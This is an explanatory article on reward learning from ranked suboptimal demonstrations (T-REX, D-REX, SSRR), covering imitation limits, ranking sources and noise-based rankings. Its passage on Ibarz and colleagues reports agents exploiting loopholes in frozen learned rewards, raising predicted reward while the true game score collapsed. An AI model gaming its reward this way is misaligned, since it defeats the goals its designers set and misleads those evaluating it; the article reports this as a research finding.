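# Learning rewards from ranked suboptimal demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator

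## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator's level

Learning from ranked demonstrations is a machine learning method for training an agent to outperform its demonstrator at a task. Researchers collect recorded attempts at the task, most or all of them flawed, and rank them from worst to best. A program uses the ranking to infer a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and the agent then practises until its behaviour scores highly. The best-known versions, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) and D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), date from 2019.

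The method is a form of imitation learning, which usually does not aim to outperform the demonstrator. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that an imitating agent is not designed to find better solutions than the expert it copies. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling" that even perfect imitation would not raise.

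### Rewards, returns and two senses of "outperform"

Suppose a person with a joystick steers a small wheeled robot across a cluttered room to its charging dock. The robot responds late, so the person clips chair legs, overshoots and takes detours. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, heading and speed) and the joystick supplies an *action*. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward $r(s)$ for each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The record of one crossing is a *trajectory*; a trajectory that the learner receives as data is a *demonstration*. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected *return* is

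$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right].$$

Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. It needs a reward function, which people find hard to write. For example, the person who wants the robot to reach the dock soon and without knocks has to decide how many seconds one knock is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. The reward that expresses what the demonstrator wants is the *true reward*, $R^*$, which the learner never sees. In experiments it is usually a game score or a simulator's reward, which the researchers hide during training and then use to evaluate the result.

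Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced D-REX, distinguish two senses of outperforming. A policy outperforms the demonstrator if its expected return under $R^*$ exceeds the *average* return of the demonstrations, and it outperforms the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the *highest*. In their data for the Atari game Breakout, the average was 34.5 points and the best was 59, so a policy that averaged 45 would outperform the demonstrator but not the best demonstration. The second standard is rather harsh because it compares a policy's typical run with the demonstrator's luckiest one.

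### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If a demonstrator always brakes late before a dock, training treats late braking as correct.

A perfect clone would therefore earn the demonstrator's average return, but real clones often earn less. A small error takes the robot to a spot where the person never drove. The clone has no example to follow there, so it errs again and drifts further. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits Ross and co-authors with first formalising this accumulation of errors, in 2011. Their remedy was to keep an expert available to suggest actions in the states the imitator reaches.

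Imitating a demonstrator more accurately brings the learner's value closer to the demonstrator's, and perfect imitation only matches it. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved that if the learner picks the wrong action with error rate $\varepsilon$, its value differs from the demonstrator's by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or the order of $\varepsilon$ if the demonstrator is near-optimal. Under these bounds, a poor demonstrator therefore takes more data to copy than a good one.

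### Inferring a reward, and ending up with a copy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour and then trains a policy on it. This looks more promising because a person's goals may be better than their execution, but the classical methods still produce policies that only match the demonstrator, as the algebra shows.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. For the robot, the features might be touching a chair and being near the dock. The value of a policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ collects the expected discounted total of each feature. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin falls below a small $\varepsilon$. A mixture of the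 resulting policies, call it $\tilde\pi$, then has feature totals within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's $\mu_E$. With weights of length at most 1,

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds whatever the true weights are, so the algorithm need not recover them, and Abbeel and Ng stress that it may not. But the bound also limits how much better the robot can do than the person. If the person averages three knocks per crossing, the robot will average about three too. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of them demonstrated several styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced this style, with the collision feature averaging 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, and the learned weight on collisions was positive.

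*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) made the idea probabilistic. It starts from noisy, imperfect driving data and assumes, roughly, that the probability of a demonstrator producing a trajectory grows exponentially with the trajectory's return. The model can then explain an occasional knock as noise rather than a preference for knocking. However, the best-fitting weights still make the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated ones, so the fitted policy remains tied to the demonstrator's performance.

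Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the dependence on hand-picked features. A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under every reward function. Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL over all possible reward functions, with no penalty on their complexity, followed by RL, yields exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The learned policy therefore only matches the demonstrator's expected return under the true reward.

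Their own method, GAIL, is more direct. It alternates between training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's and using RL to move the policy towards pairs that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. Ideally, the classifier eventually can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart. This procedure does not distinguish a good crossing of the room from a bad one, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) attributes GAIL's limited performance on data of mixed quality to this treatment of every demonstration as optimal.

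Results in the D-REX paper broadly support the theory, with some exceptions. Brown and colleagues ran cloning and GAIL on flawed demonstrations of nine tasks and reported the best of three training runs. Each method beat the demonstrator's average on three tasks and the best demonstration on one. Cloning beat the best demonstration in the game Q\*bert (1,014 points against 850), and GAIL did so with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper (2,700 against 1,168). GAIL did very poorly in Breakout, where it scored 0.3. The imitation objective aims only to match the demonstrator, but a policy that fails to match it can score higher as well as lower.

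### When copying averages out mistakes

One well-understood way for an imitator to outperform its demonstrators depends on their mistakes being random. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that exactly reproduces a mixture of experts earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. To exceed it, the model needs *low-temperature sampling*, which concentrates its choices on the action it rates most probable. If an expert acts optimally most of the time and at random otherwise, the most probable action is the optimal one, so the model avoids the expert's random errors. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300, and at low temperature both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and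 colleagues attribute to less diverse data.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the demonstrations share. In simulations from *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and erred independently answered over 80% of queries correctly. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions. When the robot's driver slips to the left and right, the errors cancel out, but the driver also habitually brakes late, so late braking is the most common action in the recordings and averaging preserves it. According to the D-REX paper, cloning a single demonstrator can be expected to improve on that demonstrator only slightly at best, and only if the mistakes are close to uniformly random.

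### From justifying the demonstrations to explaining their order

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the T-REX paper, changed what the inferred reward has to do. Classical IRL, in their words, seeks a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, one under which the demonstrator $\pi_E$ looks near-optimal:

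$$J(\pi_E \mid R) \ge J(\pi \mid R) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

T-REX seeks a reward that "explains" the ranking. Whenever trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, it should have the higher return:

$$J(\tau_i \mid R) < J(\tau_j \mid R).$$

A reward of zero in every state satisfies the first condition but not the second. Every policy earns zero, so the first condition becomes $0 \ge 0$ and any demonstrator counts as optimal. The second becomes $0 < 0$, which is false, so a single pair of unequally ranked attempts rules out the zero reward. Practical IRL algorithms add a margin or an entropy term to avoid this trivial solution, but the reward they select still scores the demonstrator's behavior too highly.

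A person drives a robot through three crossings of equal length, with five knocks, then three, then one. Feature matching aims for the average of three knocks. A reward of −1 per knock gives undiscounted returns of −5, −3 and −1, which match the ranking. It also extrapolates beyond the demonstrations by giving a crossing without knocks a return of 0, so RL can use it to search for a better crossing than any the person achieved. But if the person also drove more slowly each time, a reward for slowness would fit the ranking equally well, and a robot that maximised it would never leave its starting place.

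Two earlier lines of work had already got past the demonstrator, each with extra help from people. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, presented in 2007, kept Abbeel and Ng's features but assumed that the designer knows the sign of each one: speed is good, collisions are bad. Their algorithm picks the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights that respect those signs,

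$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right],$$

where $\psi$ ranges over mixtures of policies. The advantage $v^*$ is never negative, so up to estimation error the apprentice does at least as well as the expert, and the upper bound disappears. Given a fast but careless driver with 1.1 collisions per second, feature matching also produced 1.1, and the new algorithm 0.5 at the same speed. Given a driver who crashed on purpose, it produced a policy with no collisions at all. It got the same figures with no demonstrator, which shows where the improvement came from: the signs did the work. If the designer is unsure of them and enters every feature in both its positive and its negative form, $v^*$ drops to zero and the algorithm mimics again.

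In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without demonstrations. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's own behaviour and chose the one they preferred. The researchers fitted a neural network reward model to these choices while using RL to train the policy on the learned reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched RL on the true reward in simulated robot tasks; with 5,500, it gave more mixed results on Atari games. It also worked on tasks that a person can recognise but not perform, such as backflips, which the simulated Hopper robot learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

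However, people had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them only at the start, the learned reward captured only part of what mattered, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. T-REX also collects all its human judgments before RL begins. It may work better because its demonstrations should cover more of the task than an untrained agent's behaviour does, but no one corrects the reward when the policy reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

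### Two kinds of grounding

Imitation limits performance, but it also has a safety benefit, because a good copy stays within what the human did. It may knock over a chair, but only about as often as the human would. Classical IRL shares this grounding in *behaviour*, even though it has a reward function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the "reward" in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that distinguishes the human from every policy found so far. The next policy scores well only if it passes for the human, and the algorithm updates the classifier each time a policy fails to do so.

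A policy can instead be grounded in an objective, where human judgments determine the reward that RL maximises and the policy may do anything that raises it. Christiano and colleagues' agents receive new judgments throughout training. A T-REX agent relies on one ranking, fixed in advance, of demonstrations that are all worse than the behaviour it should produce. A robot that crosses the room without bumping into anything and a robot that stands still both depart from the demonstrations, and both may score higher than any person did. Does a policy trained on such a reward keep any of imitation's grounding in behaviour, or does it take on the full risk of optimising a learned proxy for what people want?

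## Choosing demonstrations and ranking them by judgment, score or time

T-REX can learn from demonstrations that don't include actions, because it fits a reward to states alone. The demonstrations can be ranked without numerical scores. But if the ranking doesn't reflect a preference, the learned reward can match that preference only by chance.

### What the demonstrations must contain

The demonstrations have to differ in quality. Brown and colleagues made most of the demonstrations for their T-REX experiments by training agents on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. They saved the policy at regular intervals and recorded one attempt from each saved version. For the simulated robots they kept only the worst attempts, such as the bottom 9 of 100 for Hopper. For each Atari game they used 12 full episodes. In the racing game Enduro the agent scored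 nothing for its first 3,000 training updates, and attempts that all score zero can't be ranked, so they began recording at update 3,100.

The attempts also have to differ in the features that matter. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let $\mu(\tau)$ collect the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the weights must satisfy

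$$w \cdot \left[\mu(\tau_j) - \mu(\tau_i)\right] > 0.$$

If a feature has the same total in both attempts, it cancels, and the comparison gives no information about its weight. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues count this as an advantage because a feature that is equally common in good and bad attempts probably has no effect on the true reward, so the learner can ignore it. This inference is unsafe for anything the demonstrator always avoids. Suppose a staircase opens off the robot's room and the person never drove the robot near it. Every crossing then contains zero falls downstairs, so no ranking of the crossings can give falling a negative weight. A policy trained on the ranking may therefore drive near the stairs, whereas a clone would keep away from them as the person did.

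A related problem arises when features always change together, as when the driver's knocks and speed both fell. One quick, clean crossing ranked near the top, or one slow, clumsy crossing ranked near the bottom, would be evidence against a reward for slowness.

Bad attempts are valuable because they show what to avoid, and reward models trained on few of them may misjudge failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction, on real robot attempts that people had also scored. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as the people did. For tool use, they matched people on 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models gave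 it high rewards. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes, though tool use may also be harder to judge from video.

Researchers can make some kinds of bad examples from good ones. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started with about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all successful. They cut some videos short and paired others with instructions the robot had not carried out, which helped them build a training set of 45,000 scored episodes. However, a shortened video shows an unfinished task but doesn't teach a model what a spill or a collision looks like.

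### The labour of ranking

Twelve demonstrations give $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs, but a person who judges consistently can rank the demonstrations with about 30 comparisons. The remaining comparisons follow from those: if B beats A and C beats B, then C beats A. Similarly, a learned return that orders the 11 adjacent pairs correctly must order all 66 correctly. The other 55 pairs still add training examples because T-REX compares snippets, which are short stretches cut from the trajectories, and the order of full trajectories does not determine the order of every pair of snippets.

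In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with a method that needs thousands. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the approach of Christiano and colleagues by first training the agent to imitate an expert. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play throughout training. Brown and colleagues report 3,400 labels, but the scores they quote come from runs with 6,800. At the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 would take a person about nine hours. Ranking demonstrations saves less time than the ratio of labels suggests, since the person has to watch whole episodes. Both counts are also partly hypothetical, because in most of these experiments a program with access to the game score did the judging.

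The extra labels did help. On the seven games that both papers cover, T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored higher in the other four. T-REX did well given that its demonstrations were far worse, but it did not clearly win. Continued labelling also mattered for safety. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed. With continued labelling, annotators could mark such behaviour down once it became common, so Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards, the kind T-REX always trains on.

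### Who or what decides the order

The demonstrator is the natural judge, since only they know what they were trying to do. They can compare attempts in pairs or rate each on a scale, and they can recognise a good attempt even if they are too slow to produce one themselves. But the D-REX paper calls ranking "tedious and error prone", and it is hardest when the attempts are of similar quality. Demonstrators also can't rank old recordings if they are no longer available. Brown and colleagues' T-REX experiments used scores, outside raters and time instead of the demonstrators' own rankings.

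Outside raters can judge any recording, but they apply their own idea of the task. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors, who disagreed with the game score on 5% to 10% of labels. In some games, the contractors' consistent preferences did more harm than their accidental mistakes. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues count these preferences as errors because they judge labels against the game score. In a task without a score, it would be harder to be confident that the raters were wrong.

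Raters who have to pick the better of two crossings may also differ in how they weigh speed against knocks. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to keep such considerations separate. People watch two full robot trajectories and compare them along several axes, which they can name themselves in ordinary language. A single reward model then learns to score a trajectory on whichever axis the user specifies. Someone still has to trade speed against care, but can do so explicitly when the robot is deployed.

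A known score ranks demonstrations consistently with no extra work, but any flaw in the score carries over to the ranking. Brown and colleagues ranked by score in their main experiments and also for recordings of human novices playing five Atari games, where T-REX beat the best demonstration in three. If the score is available at every moment, though, RL can maximise it directly without a ranking. Scores are more useful here when people have them only for past attempts, such as a log of how long each crossing took.

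The two sources of rankings that take the least effort need no judge. A program can create a ranking by adding noise to a cloned policy, as D-REX does, or by assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones.

### How many wrong pairs the method tolerates

Brown and colleagues first tested ranking errors in Hopper, using the nine worst demonstrations. They started with the correct order, swapped randomly chosen neighbours, and measured what fraction of the 36 pairs were still ranked correctly. Over nine runs at each noise level, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs (five or six) were wrong. These errors are mild, because a few swaps between neighbours mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality and rarely put the worst above the best. They are also random, whereas a rater who prefers slow driving will make the same mistake every time.

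In the second test, Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers watched pairs of videos from the 12 demonstrations of each Atari game, with a short description of the game's goal, and were asked which player did better. Brown and colleagues collected six labels for each pair and kept the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the labels tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. The table orders the games by the share of remaining pairs where the workers' answer matched the true ranking. The T-REX score is the best of three training runs.

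| Game | Correct pairs | Best demonstration | T-REX score with workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but the accuracy of the workers' rankings does not separate the successes from the failures. T-REX also failed in Hero with the true ranking, so the workers' errors do not explain that failure. In Pong, its score fell from −2 with the true ranking to −13 with the workers' ranking, although almost 80% of the pairs were right. The percentages correspond to 34 correct and 20 wrong pairs in Beam Rider, and 34 correct and 24 wrong pairs in Enduro. Yet T-REX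 did as well in Beam Rider as it had with the true ranking, while its score in Enduro fell from 587 to 0.

Four extra errors seem unlikely to explain this by themselves. In a percentage, a mix-up between two nearly equal attempts counts the same as one between the best and the worst, and the paper does not report which pairs the workers got wrong. Enduro was also trained differently. Rewards trained on short snippets had earned no points, so Brown and colleagues used thinned-out full episodes instead, with 2,000 pairs rather than 6,000. Chance probably matters too, since the Q\*bert agent scored twice as much with the workers' faulty ranking as with the true one, and the errors are unlikely to have helped. The 15% figure from Hopper is therefore a poor guide to other tasks. Beam Rider tolerated 37%, and anyone who ranks by hand would still need to check the learned reward.

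### Treating later attempts as better

A person learning to drive the robot usually improves over time, as does an RL agent, so later attempts can be ranked above earlier ones. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations from their simulated robots this way, ignoring the returns and using only the order in which PPO had produced them. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner and Ant is a four-legged walker. Like Hopper, both should move forward as fast as possible. The table gives the average distance travelled.

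| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah, 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper, 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper, 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
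| Ant, 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Ranking by time beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, Ant with 40 demonstrations, neither it nor the true ranking did. Ranking by time beat the true ranking in four settings. It beat imitation less consistently, as GAIL travelled further than the time-ranked policy in Ant with 40 demonstrations and in Hopper with 18 (12.63 against 11.17).

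These are favourable conditions, because PPO was training on the true reward and improved fairly steadily. The assumption that later attempts are better fails when the learner stops improving. During Enduro's first 3,000 updates, ranking by time would have produced thousands of false preferences between attempts that all scored zero. The assumption fails more seriously when the learner gets worse, as a tired driver does, or starts to pursue a different goal. Ranking by time also ranks attempts by anything else that changes steadily. If the robot's battery ran down over the afternoon, attempts with less charge would rank higher, and a reward that could detect the charge could learn to treat a low battery as a sign of good driving.

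### Treating later moments as better

Robotics researchers now apply the same assumption within a single recording. In a successful video of length $T$, they label the frame at time $t$ with progress $t/T$, and train a model to predict this label from the images and the instruction. This produces large amounts of training data without human judgment, but it works only for successful attempts, because elapsed time doesn't indicate how much progress a failed attempt has made.

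In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a model on both progress labels and comparisons much like those of T-REX. The model is built on a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, and its training data contain over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. It predicts progress frame by frame for successful videos, and it predicts which of two videos better carries out the instruction. The researchers generate the comparisons automatically by pairing a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. They reduce both videos to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

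Training on comparisons made the rewards much better at ranking attempts. The developers measured how well the final rewards matched the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. On a robot, RL with Robometer's reward raised a pretrained policy's success rate at a single-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. RL with the RoboReward model's scores reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

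Even so, such models still tend to treat the passage of time as progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real robot videos. A popular test measures how closely predicted progress in successful videos tracks elapsed time. A dummy evaluator that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every real model. Robometer detected 87% of the moments when the task advanced but only 26% of those when it went backwards. Its training on reversed videos may help less than hoped, because a robot dropping a cup does not look like a reversed video of a robot picking one up.

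Human demonstrations contain many small setbacks, such as a poor grip, a misplaced block or a second try. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank states by time by default and add human judgment where that order is wrong. An annotator marks the moment when the person begins to correct a mistake. Training then includes pairs in which the states shortly before and shortly after that moment rank above the states immediately around it. The resulting model, ReTVL, scored the state before a mistake higher than the mistake itself in 74% of comparisons, compared with 8.6% for Robometer. It used only 30 annotated recordings per task.

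Qin and colleagues then used ReTVL to weight the parts of each demonstration in behavioural cloning, so their policies still imitate rather than maximise the learned value. Over four real tasks with 20 trials each, the policies succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 63% when the weights came from a model trained on progress alone and 41% with ordinary cloning.

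## Generating a ranking automatically

In D-REX, Brown and colleagues had a program make and rank the bad attempts, so the method needs neither a judge nor a record of improvement. The program clones the demonstrator, makes the clone act at random more and more often, and ranks attempts with less randomness higher. This works on old recordings that nobody ranked, and on attempts too similar for anyone to rank. However, D-REX needs the recorded actions, which T-REX can do without, and a simulator or robot to run the noisy clones on.

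### From a clone to a ranking

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose several noise levels $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the noisy policy takes a uniformly random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the clone's action otherwise.
3. Run the noisy policy several times at each level and record the trajectories.
4. Rank every trajectory above all those with more noise. Trajectories from the same level count as equal.
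5. Fit a reward to this ranking as T-REX does, then train a new policy on the reward with RL.

Brown and colleagues cloned each Atari player from ten demonstrations and each robot, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a single run of 1,000 steps. For Atari they used noise levels of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, with 20 runs at each. For the robots they used 20 levels evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each. Each schedule produces 100 trajectories. The Atari schedule has ten pairs of levels with $20 \times 20$ comparisons per pair, which gives 4,000 ranked pairs of trajectories, compared with the 66 that T-REX got from its 12 demonstrations.

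The lowest Atari noise level is 0.02 rather than 0 because a clone that always picks the same action in the same state can get stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may never release a new ball after losing one. For the robots, Brown and colleagues dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which removed 85 of the 190 pairs of levels. They found that this made reward learning more stable, presumably because runs from neighbouring levels are often ranked in the wrong order.

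Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

### Why more noise should mean worse behaviour

D-REX rests on two assumptions: the clone performs better than random play, and its performance falls as noise rises. Brown and colleagues support the second with a calculation. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the clone takes the optimal action, $|A|$ the number of available actions, and $T$ the number of steps in a run. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the clone chooses, and it is wrong with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\epsilon$ the action is random, and it is wrong with probability $(|A|-1)/|A|$. The overall probability of a suboptimal action is therefore

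$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|} \approx 1 - \beta(1-\epsilon),$$

where the approximation holds if there are many actions. The expected number of suboptimal actions in a run is then

$$T\left(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\right).$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, a clone that acts optimally 60% of the time makes about 400 suboptimal choices without noise. At the five Atari noise levels, from lowest to highest, it makes about 412, 550, 700, 850 and 1,000. Individual runs usually stay close to these averages. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the standard deviation is about 16, while the average at the next level is 150 higher. The ranking is less reliable for short runs. Over 20 steps, the averages at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$ are 11 and 14, and the noisier run would contain fewer suboptimal actions roughly one time in eight.

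The approximation also hides a condition. The exact formula can be rearranged as

$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta) + \epsilon\left(\beta - \frac{1}{|A|}\right),$$

which rises with noise only if $\beta$ is greater than $1/|A|$, the chance that a random action is optimal. In a game with four actions, a clone that is right only 20% of the time makes fewer mistakes as noise increases, and D-REX would rank its runs backwards. This is where the assumption that the clone beats random play comes in.

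The derivation also assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action, that $\beta$ is the same in every state, and that the states visited are independent of one another. The last assumption ignores the clone's accumulating errors. To allow for them, Brown and colleagues add a bound showing that the noisy clone's cost exceeds an optimal policy's by at most $T^2(1-\beta(1-\epsilon))$. This bound increases with noise, but because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that noise raises the cost.

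More importantly, the calculation counts suboptimal actions, but the ranking is supposed to reflect returns. A robot in the middle of an empty floor can make a dozen random moves with little effect on its return, while a single random move beside a chair can make it hit the chair. Experiments therefore provide better evidence. Brown and colleagues plotted the true return against noise for two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that the average return fell almost steadily until it reached the level of random play. However, these averages cover 5 or 20 runs, whereas D-REX ranks individual runs and will put some in the wrong order.

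### What the ranking takes from people

A program can compute the whole ranking from the demonstrations, a simulator and a random number generator, without anyone judging the new trajectories. The ranking adds information about the environment because it shows what happens when an agent departs from the demonstrated behaviour.

Adding noise can provide examples of failures that the demonstrations lack. The robot's driver never went near the staircase, so the recordings contain no falls to contrast with that caution, and no ranking of them could penalise falling. A noisy clone will sometimes fall, and more often at higher noise levels, so a reward fitted to D-REX's ranking can penalise falling. On a physical robot, each such example requires a real fall.

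The ranking also depends on the assumption that whatever the demonstrator does consistently is better than acting at random. Brown and colleagues expect the true reward to favour features that are more common in the cleaner trajectories. But if a driver habitually brakes late, the clone does too, and random actions disrupt the habit. Late braking is then most common in the highest-ranked trajectories, so the learned reward may favour it. The same reward should also penalise knocks, because they become more common with noise. Whether RL produces a better driver depends on which of these patterns the network learns. Ranking by noise provides no way to put a crossing with early braking at the top, as a person ranking the crossings could.

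Some human judgement does enter through the designers' choices. For Atari, Brown and colleagues added to the bottom of the ranking a few runs in which the agent does nothing, and they acknowledge that this encodes domain knowledge. Several later methods also repair the noise ranking by adding information, so the source of that information matters for each one.

### Order without distance

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX discards the noise levels once it has used them to order the trajectories. Consider three trajectories with increasing noise and learned returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The ranking loss that D-REX takes from T-REX tries to make the cleaner trajectory of each pair win. Only two of the three comparisons involve $r_2$, so the best value of $r_2$ maximises

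$$\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} + \log\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

The comparison with the cleaner trajectory pushes $r_2$ down, and the comparison with the noisier one pushes it up. The strength of each push depends only on the gap between the two returns, so they balance when the gaps are equal:

$$r_2 = \frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

This result does not depend on the noise levels. If three trajectories have noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, the middle one gets a return halfway between the other two. It gets the same return if its noise level is 1%, although it should then be almost as good as the one without noise.

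The problem is somewhat less severe than the theorem suggests. The proof holds $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed and lets the returns take any value, but in practice a network computes each return by summing rewards over states. A run with 1% noise passes through many of the same kinds of state as a run with none, so the network will tend to give the two similar returns regardless of which returns minimise the loss. The objection still holds, because the loss uses only the order of the noise levels. An error in the distances between returns may not change which of two trajectories scores higher, but it can change how the reward trades a small gain against a large risk, and how it extends to behaviour better than the clone's.

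*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a different counterexample to the same loss. For a task with a single decision, it constructs a finite set of rankings for which the truly optimal behaviour is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount under every best-fitting reward. The paper also applies this result to D-REX, which uses the same loss, but does not show that noise would produce such rankings in practice.

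### Fitting a curve to the noise

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates how quickly performance falls with noise and then fits a reward to those estimates. They first measured the true relationship by adding noise to fully trained policies in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. Performance often stayed high at first, dropped steeply, and then levelled off near random play. They described this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters:

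$$\sigma(\epsilon) = \frac{c}{1+\exp\left(-k(\epsilon-x_0)\right)} + y_0.$$

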